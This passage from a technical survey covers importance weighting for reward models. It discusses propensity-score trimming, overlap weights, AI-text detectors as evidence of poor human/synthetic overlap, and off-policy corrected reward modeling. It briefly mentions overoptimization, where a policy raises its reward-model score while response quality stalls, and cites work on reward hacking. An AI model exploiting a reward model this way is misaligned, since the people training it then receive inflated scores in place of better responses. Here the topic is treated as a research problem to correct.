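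Other methods solve for weights directly, without a propensity score. Entropy balancing (Hainmueller, 2012), which is unrelated to the entropy weights in the table, finds the most even weights that make the weighted source means equal the target means on a list of features. The resulting weights are proportional to exp(λ · features), with λ chosen to satisfy the constraints. If the list includes the share of outlines, no solution exists, and the software's failure is a useful warning. If it includes only average length, extra weight on the essays may satisfy the constraint exactly even though the outlines are still missing. The weighted source then matches the target only on the listed features, which is enough if the average loss is a linear function of them. Since the method forces the listed features to balance, a balance check has to use other features.

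### The 0.1 to 0.9 rule

Crump and colleagues proposed discarding patients with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, explain that when the scores follow a beta distribution, this rule approximates the cutoff that minimizes the variance of the estimated treatment effect.

The derivation starts from the cost of including a patient. If outcomes are equally noisy in both groups, a patient with score e contributes variance in proportion to

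k = 1/e + 1/(1 − e) = 1/[e(1 − e)].

If the retained patients make up a share q of the population and their variance terms k average k̄, the variance of the estimate is proportional to k̄/q. Adding a few patients with term k increases the sum of the terms but also increases q, and the variance falls only if k is less than 2k̄. The best rule is therefore to keep every patient whose term is below twice the average among those kept.

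A cutoff of 0.1 corresponds to k = 11.1, so it is optimal when the average of 1/(e(1 − e)) among the retained patients is about 5.6, where e is a patient's propensity score. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the optimal cutoff is 0.102.

For reweighting, the rule has two defects. It discards low-scoring source examples, whose tiny weights cause no trouble, and its results depend on how many target examples the analyst collected. With equal numbers of source and target examples, it keeps the casual replies and plain explanations and removes the essays. With five times as many source examples as target examples, the scores fall to 0.04, 0.09 and 0.84, and it keeps only the essays. A limit on the density ratio avoids this dependence.

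A variance rule adapted to reweighting would still remove the essays, although they make up more than half of the target distribution. The variance penalty for including a kind of target example would be its density ratio, which is 26 for essays and at most 0.5 for the other two kinds.

### Overlap weights and the relative density ratio

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, proposed weighting each patient by the probability of belonging to the other group. For a source example, this weight is e, the probability of belonging to the target. Because the weights are probabilities, they cannot exceed 1, and no cutoff is necessary.

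With equal sample sizes, e = p_t/(p_s + p_t), and so

e = ½ × p_t/(½p_s + ½p_t).

The fraction on the right is the relative density ratio for an even mixture of source and target. The constant ½ cancels when the weights are normalized, so the two methods give the same weighted population, with a distribution proportional to p_s × p_t/(p_s + p_t). With unequal samples, e corresponds to a mixture with a target share of n_t/(n_s + n_t). The first section's relative ratio, with 10% target and 90% source, is therefore equivalent to overlap weighting with nine source examples per target example.

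Li and colleagues showed that overlap weights give the smallest asymptotic variance of any weights in this family. Their result is for treatment effects, where both groups have outcomes. In reweighting, only the source has labels, and the variance is proportional to E[h²/(1 − e)]/E[h]². This is smallest when h = 1 − e, which means no weighting. The result is therefore not a reason to use overlap weights on preference data.

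They also balance the means of the features exactly if the scores come from an ordinary logistic regression. Fitting the regression forces the sum of x over target examples to equal the sum of e × x over all examples. Subtracting the target's part from both sides gives

Σ_target (1 − e)x = Σ_source e × x.

The weighted source therefore matches a weighted version of the target, in which examples unlike the source receive little weight. A developer has to compare this weighted target with the original to see how much it has changed.

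### Does a changed target still answer the question?

Matsouaka and Zhou defend the need to "move the goalpost" to the overlap population, the patients for whom doctors could reasonably choose either treatment and whom a randomized trial would enroll. In their view, doctors often already know how to treat patients with propensity scores near 0 or 1, so nobody needs the average effect of treating those patients differently. As an example, they cite studies of breastfeeding that include mothers who cannot breastfeed. They expect efforts to repair the propensity model or impose balance to fail when medical practice itself causes the lack of overlap.

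Kang and Schafer object to removing the cases with the largest weights. In their setting, these are respondents who closely resemble nonrespondents, so they provide the best information about the people whose answers are missing. Kang and Schafer prefer to keep these cases and use them in a model that predicts the outcome. In their simulation with 1,000 people, a plain regression had an error of 1.7 even though it was also misspecified.

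The choice of population can change the average treatment effect substantially. Matsouaka and colleagues simulated patients whose average treatment effect was 54.75. The average effect in the overlap population was 69.87 when 17% of patients received the treatment and 38.79 when 83% did. The distributions of patients and treatment effects were the same in both cases, which differed only in how treatment was assigned.

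The medical argument for trimming doesn't apply well to preference data. A doctor won't give a drug to a patient who cannot take it, but a model that writes outlines will keep writing them, and the reward model will have to score them. A developer who trims the target can report the result for the remaining part and state the share removed. That result answers the original question only if the developer also avoids using the reward model on the removed part or checks it there another way.

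### Inference after trimming

Some analysts trim only to stabilize the estimate and still want the average for the original target. Ma and Wang (2018) showed in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* that the usual confidence intervals are then invalid even in large samples. The estimate may not be normally distributed, and the bias from trimming can be too large to ignore, depending on how close the probabilities come to zero and how much the analyst trims.

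The exponential example from the section on heavy tails shows how large this bias can be. With 10,000 draws, removing all weights above 155 deletes about one example, but 4.6% of the target distribution lies above that limit. The average weight is then 0.046 too low, nearly twice its standard error of 0.024. With the limit fixed, more data reduces the standard error but not the bias, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true value.

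Ma and Wang correct the estimate for this bias, use resampling to approximate the estimate's actual distribution, and choose the trimming threshold by minimizing an estimate of the mean squared error. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) similarly finds that when the weighted outcomes have infinite variance, the bias shrinks too slowly to ignore unless their distribution is symmetric. Matsouaka and colleagues point out that such corrections assume the lack of overlap is due to chance. These corrections cannot recover the loss on outlines.

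### Two clinical cases

Two studies from 2026 show how little data can remain after weighting. In both, researchers tried to estimate from hospital records how patients would have fared under a treatment policy learned by a computer.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The effective sample size (ESS) was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14. Each weight was a product over only two decisions, so to produce the largest one, the model of doctors' behavior must have assigned a probability below 1 in 30 million to at least one treatment the patient actually received. A sample of 45,000 patients is too small to estimate such a probability, so the estimate reflects the fitted model more than medical practice.

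Rhee compares the ESS with "a commonly recommended practical threshold" of 10%, citing Kang and Schafer, but their article contains no such threshold and doesn't discuss the ESS. Its closest rule of thumb is that confidence intervals begin to deteriorate when the bias exceeds about 40% of the estimate's standard deviation. A percentage alone is also a poor standard, because 10% would be about 4,500 patients in this registry but only 50 in a study of 500. With an ESS of 94, a 95% confidence interval for the share of patients with a good recovery, about 71% here, would extend roughly 9 percentage points either way.

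Rhee rejected weighting for the main analysis and used a fitted model of outcomes instead. A supporting analysis of 44,974 patients included a separate analysis of the 9,900 with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Crump and colleagues' rule would therefore have removed 78% of the 44,974 patients.

The sepsis study had far fewer patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours, and a second model choose among the proposals. They limited each decision's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which affected 47% of the ratios. Even with this limit, the ESS among 500 test patients was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight.

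Even a simpler model trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size (ESS) of 2.46, a low value that would be expected of a policy that departs from their choices. Small differences between the imitation model and the fitted model of doctors' behavior multiplied over each patient's decisions, which numbered almost ten on average.

Pei and colleagues used a doubly robust method to estimate the policy's value on a scale from −1 to 1. The policy scored 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.97, and the doctors scored 0.67. The interval is narrow for an ESS of 1.9, but it leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted models. Nearly half of the policy's advantage comes from the weighted corrections to the outcome model's predictions. The same method estimated the value of a random-dose policy at −1.5, which is outside the possible range.

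For a second hospital, Pei and colleagues also mixed each policy with the doctors' own behavior before estimating anything. They used the largest share of the new policy that met two conditions at every time step: the ESS was at least 10 and at least 10% of the number of validation patients, and no patient had more than 10% of the weight. The policy's estimated advantage there was 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.17. Like overlap weighting, mixing stabilized the estimate by changing its target, so this result is for a blend of the language-model policy and the doctors' usual practice.

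## Can the density ratio between human-written and synthetic text be estimated?

Hospital records list many of the facts that doctors consider, so researchers can estimate a propensity score from a limited set of variables. Written responses have no such list, so a classifier that estimates the density ratio between human-written and model-written text has to learn the differences from the text itself.

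The classifier learns the density ratio for a kind of text from how many examples come from the target and how many from the source. If a kind of text is nine times as common in the target as in the source, a tenth of such texts in an evenly mixed pool come from the source, which gives a ratio of nine. If none of them come from the source, the data show only that the ratio is large.

### Why near-perfect classifiers give poor ratios

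Most classifiers of this kind minimize the logistic loss. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of source and target texts, and the classifier assigns odds r to texts like x. Their contribution to the expected loss is proportional to

p_t(x) log(1 + 1/r) + p_s(x) log(1 + r).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = p_t(x)/p_s(x). With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the odds therefore equal the density ratio.

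Large ratios are hard to estimate from limited data because errors in them barely change the classifier's loss. If the true ratio is 1,000, an estimate of 100 raises the average loss on such texts by only 0.007 nats, while a classifier that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69. Accuracy doesn't change, because the classifier assigns these texts to the target either way, but their weights are ten times too small. If the two samples are perfectly separable, the loss keeps falling as the predicted odds grow, so the weights depend on when training stops.

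In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this failure the density-chasm problem and observed it when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. They illustrated it with a normal source with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal target with a standard deviation of one millionth. The classifier had the right form and only one unknown parameter, yet 10,000 samples gave an estimate far from the true value. Exponential increases in the sample size reduced the error only linearly. The KL divergence of the target from the source is 13 nats in this example, so the problem can also occur below 20 nats. At 0.05 nats per token, a response reaches 13 nats after about 270 tokens.

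### Ten responses with 99% of the weight

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 10,000 human-written responses and 10,000 from the target model. The classifier gives 9,990 of the human-written responses a 0.001 probability of coming from the target and the other ten a probability of 0.99. The weights are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001, for the 9,990 responses and 0.99/0.01, or 99, for the ten. The total weight is about 10 for the first group and 990 for the second, so ten responses hold 99% of the weight. The effective sample size (ESS) is 1,000²/98,010, or about 10.

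The average weight is 0.1 instead of 1. If the probabilities are right, the human-written responses cover only a tenth of the target distribution. In that case, about 9,000 of the model's responses have scores closer to 1 than any human-written response.

But the probabilities may be slightly wrong. If the ten responses had a probability of 0.999, each would have a weight of 999 and the average weight would be exactly 1, while the ESS would still be 10. A change in the third decimal place of ten predictions can therefore determine whether the source appears to miss 90% of the target or none of it.

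An underfitted classifier hides the problem. Suppose its only input is whether a response has more than 200 words, which is true of 40% of the human-written responses and 60% of the model's. It gives long responses a 0.6 probability of being the model's and short ones 0.4, which is correct given length alone. The weights are 1.5 and 0.67, their average is 1, and the ESS is 8,571. These diagnostics look excellent, but the responses haven't changed, so just as much of the target is missing as before. Stopping a larger classifier's training early can have a similar effect.

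### How well detectors separate human and model text

Detectors of AI-written text perform the same classification task, so their results show how large the gap between human-written and synthetic text is in practice. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. The documents came from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of the 9,687 human-written texts in English, Gemini flagged one and Pangram flagged none. Memorization of the public collections probably doesn't explain these results, since accuracy on 200 stories from after the detectors' training cutoffs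 was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction.

Human drafts that a model had rewritten or polished were harder to recognize as AI prose. In a smaller sample, the strongest models identified about 80% of them. Some of the edits changed only about 2% of the words, so a target distribution of lightly edited human drafts would overlap much more with human writing.

Switching from one model to another can also leave a large gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other laboratories. It named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 had no examples of these models' writing, so that low figure doesn't show that versions of the same model overlap. A classifier trained on samples from two versions might separate them easily.

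Short texts are harder to classify because each token adds only a little evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested three detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with thresholds intended to flag 5% of human-written passages. The best detector, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two language models. It identified 11% of machine-written passages at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200.

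Janga and Zhan also derived the length a detector needs when its score is an average over tokens. Let μ_s and μ_t be the average token scores for human and machine text, and let σ_s and σ_t be their standard deviations. The detector needs about

n = (1/ρ) × [(1.64σ_s + 0.84σ_t)/(μ_t − μ_s)]²

tokens to identify 80% of machine text while flagging 5% of human text. The factor ρ is at most 1 and accounts for dependence between tokens. Halving the difference in average scores quadruples the required length. For a detector based on plain token probabilities, the formula gives about 1,100 tokens.

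How well detectors separate human-written from synthetic text depends on the type of text and the prompt, as well as on the model that generated it. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) reports the in-domain accuracy of detectors trained on text from Llama 3.3 70B. With a plain prompt, accuracy was 98.8% on abstracts, 99.9% on news and 98.4% on reviews, but 88.7% on answers to questions, which are the closest to ordinary preference data. A different prompt raised that last figure to 99.9%.

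In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that commercial detectors usually classify text from base models, which are trained only to predict text, as human, but not text from the versions tuned to follow instructions. This suggests that detectors respond largely to the effects of that tuning. Text from base models may still differ from human writing in ways that a detector trained mainly on tuned models could miss.

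### What a detector's accuracy implies

A detector's results set an upper limit on the ESS of correctly weighted data. Let α be the share of target texts that it flags and β the share of source texts. Replacing each text by the detector's verdict discards detail, which cannot increase the chi-squared divergence. The variance of the true weights must therefore satisfy

1 + χ² ≥ α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β),

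and the population ESS is at most n divided by the right-hand side. The table applies this to the results for Binoculars and Gemini 4 Carbon. It also includes a classifier for Kazakh text from *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026).

| Detector | Length of text | Target flagged | Source flagged | Highest ESS per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 10 tokens | 10.5% | 5.9% | 9,600 |
| Binoculars | 50 tokens | 21.6% | 4.9% | 6,200 |
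| Binoculars | 200 tokens | 59.1% | 6.8% | 1,900 |
| Kazakh classifier | 50 words | 67.3% | 1.3% | 290 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 750 words on average | 97% | 0.01% | 1 |

The last row depends on a single false positive. If the true false positive rate were 0.06%, near the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the limit would be about 6. These limits apply when one response varies. With two independent responses, the right-hand side is squared, which lowers the limit for Binoculars at 200 tokens from 1,900 to about 360.

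A detector's low accuracy puts no useful limit on how much human and AI text differ, because a better detector may find differences that a weaker one misses. On the same 860 documents, Desai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55% for GPT-4o (released in 2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Fable 5.2, although the overlap between the human and AI texts was the same each time. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a best AUC of 0.742 on a pool of abstracts, stories, news and reviews. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one. This moderate result shows only that the detectors were weak on those texts.

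High classifier accuracy proves that human and synthetic text overlap poorly, but possibly in features that don't matter. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined data sets of human and machine-written scientific abstracts. In two of them, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts, because the human texts had kept the line wrapping of their original files. Four formatting features separated the classes with an AUC of 0.996. Importance weights from a classifier trained on the raw text would depend largely on line breaks, which people comparing the abstracts might never see.

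After the formatting was cleaned, a classifier based on word frequencies could still separate the classes in those abstracts, with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.92. It scored at least 0.99 on three other collections that did not have the formatting problem. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared academic manuscripts with professionally edited versions and found that human editing can also change a detector's results. A detector's output therefore reflects a mix of authorship, style and data processing.

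This evidence rules out a useful density ratio over the whole text for typical responses of several hundred words from current instruction-tuned models. A useful ratio is more likely for very short responses and lightly edited human drafts.

### Better estimates of extreme ratios

Telescoping, the method Rhodes and colleagues proposed, replaces one difficult ratio with several easier ones. It constructs intermediate distributions p_1 to p_(m−1) between the target and the source and uses the identity

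p_t/p_s = (p_t/p_1) × (p_1/p_2) × … × (p_(m−1)/p_s).

A separate classifier estimates each factor, and the product is the full ratio. For numerical data, each intermediate example is a weighted combination of a source and a target example. For discrete data such as text, each intermediate example takes some parts from the source example and the rest from the target example. Rhodes and colleagues used the method to estimate divergences above 30 nats accurately. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) proposes a later alternative that uses one classifier with several classes.

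Telescoping assumes that the source distribution covers the target and that neighboring distributions are hard to tell apart. The second assumption is doubtful for text. If a response begins with human writing and ends with a model's, a classifier may locate the switch, so neighboring distributions could be as easy to tell apart as the original two. Each classifier must also give accurate ratios on texts unlike those it was trained on, because the final estimate multiplies all the classifiers' ratios for the same text. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this a problem in their experiments, and suggest that sharing parameters between the classifiers helps.

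Liu and colleagues developed a theory for density ratios with no upper limit. Their estimator first fits the bounded relative ratio φ = w/(aw + 1 − a), where a is the target's share of a source-target mixture. It then caps φ just below its maximum of 1/a and converts it back with w = (1 − a)φ/(1 − aφ). The conversion magnifies errors near the maximum. With a = 0.1, a true weight of 1,000 corresponds to φ = 9.91, and a half-percent error in φ changes the weight to 640 if φ is too low or 2,260 if it is too high.

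Their convergence guarantees require full support, a smooth relative ratio and a finite moment of the weights above the second. The last condition excludes the exponential example from the section on heavy tails, because its weights have infinite variance. The number of unlabeled texts must also grow as a power of the number of labeled ones. Developers can meet this requirement most easily, because a model can generate unlabeled responses with little effort.

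Both methods improve the estimate of the ratio without improving the overlap. Even with exact ratios, an accurate correction would need at least roughly exp(KL) comparisons.

### Dropping features

A developer can restore overlap by basing the ratio on fewer features. Suppose each comparison pairs a new response with a fixed reference answer. Long responses make up 10% of the human-written responses and 80% of the model's. A polished style appears in 2% of the long human responses, 95% of the long model responses and none of the short responses. The loss is 0.1 on short responses, 0.2 on long plain ones and 0.5 on long polished ones, so the true average loss on the target distribution, the model's responses, is 0.408.

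| Features in the ratio | Largest weight | ESS per 10,000 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 0.111 |
| Length | 8 | 1,552 | 0.185 |
| Length and style | 380 | 35 | 0.408 |

Weighting by length alone gives a stable estimate that is wrong by 0.22, because the long human responses are nearly all plain. Also weighting by style removes this bias but gives 20 of the 10,000 responses 76% of the weight. Weighting by length alone would be correct only if polished and plain responses of the same length had the same loss.

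The weight on length is the average of the more detailed weights. Among the long human responses, 2% have a weight of 380 and the rest have a weight of 0.41, which gives an average of 8. Averaging weights in this way never increases their variance. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* applies the principle to representations, which are short lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the input. The method has three stages:

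1. Use labeled source data to learn a representation that retains the information needed to predict the label.
2. Estimate the density ratio between the source and target representations.
3. Train the predictor on the source data with these weights.

Estimating the ratio on a lower-dimensional representation can, in theory, reduce the error substantially. The part of the error bound that comes from estimating the ratio shrinks as m^(−b/(2b+d)), where m is the sample size for that step, d is the number of dimensions and b measures the smoothness of the log ratio. With b = 2, halving this part takes about 23 times as much data in 5 dimensions, but about 4 × 10^15 times as much in 100 dimensions. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants on six synthetic and real data sets. The faster rate assumes that the representation keeps everything relevant to the label. If it doesn't,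 the relationship between representation and label can differ between source and target, and the weights cannot correct that difference.

An ordinary text embedding, which encodes a text as a list of numbers, is unlikely to discard the information that distinguishes human from machine text. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, reduced each layer of a language model's internal representation from 4,096 dimensions to 100. Simple linear classifiers could still separate human and machine text almost as well as before, and they needed only 10 to 100 training examples to come close to their best performance. A one-to-one transformation of the text can't help either, because it leaves the density ratio unchanged.

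*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) makes a similar argument about language models that grade responses. It studies intervals around the grader's scores that should contain the correct score at a chosen rate. In theory, density ratios can preserve that rate when the texts change, but the paper attributes their failure in practice to "information overload" in high-dimensional text. Its method instead computes the weights from a smaller set of variables that explain the grader's errors. Its intervals came closer to the chosen rate than those of the other methods it tested, across changes in the evaluated model, the response policy and the topic. The guarantee still depends on choosing the right variables.

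### Length and style as a test case

Some features that distinguish human from model text are safe to drop. Line wrapping from a file conversion is a good candidate if the annotators never saw it. According to Desai and colleagues, detectors also associate GPT models with curly quotation marks and Claude models with spaces around dashes. These details probably have little effect on which response people prefer, but a developer would have to check.

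Dropping length and visible formatting is much harder to justify. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Movva and colleagues, which found a strong preference for headings, lists and bold text in data from LMArena, a site where people vote on model responses. Detectors also use hedged claims, explicit morals and invented quotations, and readers plausibly care about all of these. Removing every feature that identifies a model's writing would therefore remove many of the reasons people like or dislike it.

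Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, studied a related conflict. To estimate how politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply to an email, one wants to compare polite and rude emails that are otherwise similar. Adjusting for the whole text makes this impossible, because the text determines whether an email is polite. Overlap may still hold for the other features that matter, such as the topic, so they describe the violation as apparent. Their method has four steps:

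1. Train a language model to predict the reply time for each email, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude.
2. Summarize each email by these two predictions.
3. Estimate the propensity score from the two predictions instead of the full text.
4. Combine the predictions and the propensity score in a doubly robust estimate.

The method keeps information that predicts the outcome and drops information that predicts only politeness. It requires overlap in the remaining features and readers who perceive the tone the writer intended. If the predictions are accurate, propensity scores near 0 or 1 show that overlap still fails.

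The method does not carry over fully to preference data. Gui and Veitch can drop the wording that makes an email polite even though it affects the reply, because that effect is what they want to measure. In reweighting, no other part of the calculation accounts for a dropped feature. They also have reply times for both polite and rude emails, whereas the developer has labels only for human-written responses. If those responses contain no outlines under headings, the developer cannot learn from the labels whether people like such outlines. A representation learned from those labels may discard the headings, which would make the overlap misleading.

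### Checks on an estimated ratio

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, separate the error of a weighted loss into sampling error and bias from error in the estimated ratio. If w is the true ratio and ŵ the estimated one, the bias is E_s[(w − ŵ) × loss]. More labeled comparisons don't reduce this bias, which is 0.22 when weighting by length in the example with length and style. A developer therefore has to test the ratio separately from the ESS and k-hat.

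The most direct test of the classifier is its calibration on held-out texts. The developer groups these texts by predicted probability and counts how many in each group come from the target. The highest group matters most, because a small error in probability there causes a large error in the weights. Among 1,000 texts with a predicted probability of 0.99, about ten should come from the source, compared with one if the true probability is 0.999. This difference barely affects the average calibration error, but it changes the weights tenfold. Calibration alone is not enough, since the length classifier in the earlier example would pass this test.

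Besides averaging 1, weights from the true ratio satisfy

E_s[w × f] = E_t[f]

for any feature f with a finite average, provided the source supports the target. Enabe and Provasi enforce both conditions, the second for selected features, when they train their ratio model. As with entropy balancing, only features left out of the fit can then reveal an error.

In the example with length and style, weighting the source by length raises its share of polished responses from 0.2% to 1.6%, but the share in the target is 76%. The ESS of 1,552 does not reveal this gap.

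One of these features can be whether a strong detector flags the response. Suppose it flags 0.01% of human-written responses and 97% of the model's. The length classifier's largest weight is 1.5, so weighting can raise the flagged share of the source to at most 0.015%, which leaves almost all of the difference between source and target. To learn whether that difference affects people's preferences, the developer needs labels on some of the model's own responses.

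## Does importance weighting improve a reward model?

Importance weighting isn't guaranteed to improve a reward model, even with exact density ratios, which are available when the source and target are both language models. Weights change what a model learns only under certain conditions.

### A line fitted to a curve

In large samples, weighting changes the best fit only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth (Shimodaira, 2000, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*).

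Suppose the true score of a response is the square of the number of examples it gives, and a developer fits a straight line to the scores by least squares. Most source responses give zero or one example, while most target responses give one or two.

| Examples given | True score | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 10% | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
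| 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 45% | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The unweighted line scores responses with two examples almost a full point too low, because such responses make up only a tenth of the source. Weighting gives them more influence, which lowers the average squared error on the target from 0.49 to 0.19 but raises it on the source from 0.19 to 0.49. If the developer fits a parabola instead, both the weighted and unweighted fits recover the true curve. The weights then don't help, and with noisy scores they would hurt, because they reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 responses to about 400.

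Preference data behave in the same way. If people prefer the first response of a pair with probability p and the reward model predicts q, the expected loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. A weight multiplies this loss but doesn't move its lowest point. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the general argument, which is that parameters that are right for every input minimize the average loss under any distribution of inputs. A reward model that can match people's preferences on every pair therefore needs no weights.

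A bigger network makes misspecification less likely but cannot rule it out, because the Bradley–Terry model itself may be wrong. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, no set of scores fits all three pairs, and the weights affect which pairs the reward model fits best.

### Weights that fade during training

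Deep networks can often fit every label in their training data, which leaves no errors for the importance weights to trade off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, and reduced the weight of one class by a factor of up to 256. The weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs early in training, but had almost no effect after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

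Byrd and Lipton also compared the labels that networks trained with 17 different weightings gave to each test picture. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed, compared with 78% of networks with the same weighting but different random seeds. The comparison is slightly uneven because they took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting, which removes some random variation. But weights of up to 256 would normally cause far more disagreement.

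The logistic loss explains the fading. When a reward model scores the chosen response m points above the rejected one and m is large, the pair's influence on the parameters is roughly proportional to e^(−m). A weight of w changes this to

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

which is the influence of an unweighted pair whose lead is smaller by ln w. For a weight of 100, the difference is 4.6 points. That is a lot when typical leads are one or two points. But if the data are separable, meaning that the model can rank every training pair correctly, further training keeps widening the leads. Once they reach 50 points, a difference of 4.6 hardly matters.

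Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that for linear models on separable data, the weights affect how quickly training approaches its final solution but not what that solution is. In their bound, the remaining distance after t steps shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it could require squaring the number of steps. The weights may therefore still affect the model when a developer stops training. If the data are not separable, the weights also affect the final solution.

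In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to the loss function's exponential tail. They replaced it with a tail that falls like 1/m^a, where m is the lead. A weight of w then has the same effect as dividing the lead by w^(1/a), and this effect doesn't shrink as the leads grow. On image data, their weighted loss beat the usual loss with weights by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Their analysis of unbalanced classes also favored raising the usual weights to the third power, which is the opposite of tempering.

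Regularization can preserve part of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, did so, probably because it stops the leads from growing without limit. But with an L2 penalty, the strength of the correction depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the weights. Batch normalization also helped, for reasons they could not explain, but dropout did not. When they flipped 5% of the labels, the network memorized the errors and the weights' effect still faded. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions, so they suggest subsampling as an alternative when data are plentiful.

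Early stopping is the most relevant safeguard for reward models. In a test with the language model BERT, which developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained its reward models for a single epoch. A network has little opportunity to memorize the labels in one pass through the data, so the weights' loss of effect is unlikely to be a serious problem. It could become one if a developer trains for many epochs on a small set of comparisons.

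### A reward model that follows the policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually collect comparisons of responses from a starting policy, fit a reward model to them once, and then train the policy to score higher on that model. As the policy changes, the scores keep rising but the quality of the responses levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimization as a case of covariate shift with a misspecified model. Let π_1 be the starting policy and π_i the current one. Let θ_1 be the reward-model parameters with the lowest average loss L_1 on pairs from π_1, and θ_i those with the lowest average loss L_i on pairs from π_i. With unlimited comparisons from π_1, training finds θ_1. But by the definition of θ_i,

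L_i(θ_1) ≥ L_i(θ_i).

If the two sides differ, more comparisons from π_1 won't make them equal. The fixed reward model is then an inconsistent estimate of the best one for the current policy, and policy updates that use it are generally inconsistent too. This argument applies only when the reward model is misspecified, because a model that matched people's preferences everywhere would have the lowest loss under both policies.

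The remedy is to reweight the old comparisons as the policy moves. Ideally, a developer would refit the reward model after every policy update, but this would be too slow. Ackermann and colleagues use a few long stages instead:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example responses to obtain π_1, sample pairs of responses from it, and label them.
2. Fit a reward model to the pairs with equal weights.
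3. Train the policy on 100,000 sampled responses with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the policy close to a reference model, which is π_1 in the first stage.
4. Calculate the weight of each stored pair from its probabilities under the new policy and π_1, and fit a new reward model with these weights.
5. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty. Reset the optimizer and the value function, which is PPO's prediction of the reward, and return to step 3.

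A two-stage run reweights the comparisons once, and a three-stage run reweights them twice. The procedure needs no new labels. With a one-billion-parameter model, three stages took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary PPO on the same number of responses.

### The error bound

Ackermann and colleagues also bound the error of the weighted reward model. Let θ̃ be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on n pairs. If no weight exceeds W and no loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

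L_i(θ̃) − L_i(θ_i) ≤ 4W × R_n + W × C × √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of this kind can fit random labels on n examples. Both terms are proportional to the largest weight, W, and offsetting a tenfold increase in W in the second term takes about a hundred times as many pairs. With the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments and δ = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible loss once W is above about 194, so the bound gives no information. Weights for whole responses can easily be that large.

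Tempering and capping reduce W, but the bound assumes exact density ratios, so it then no longer applies to the target.

### Results with language models

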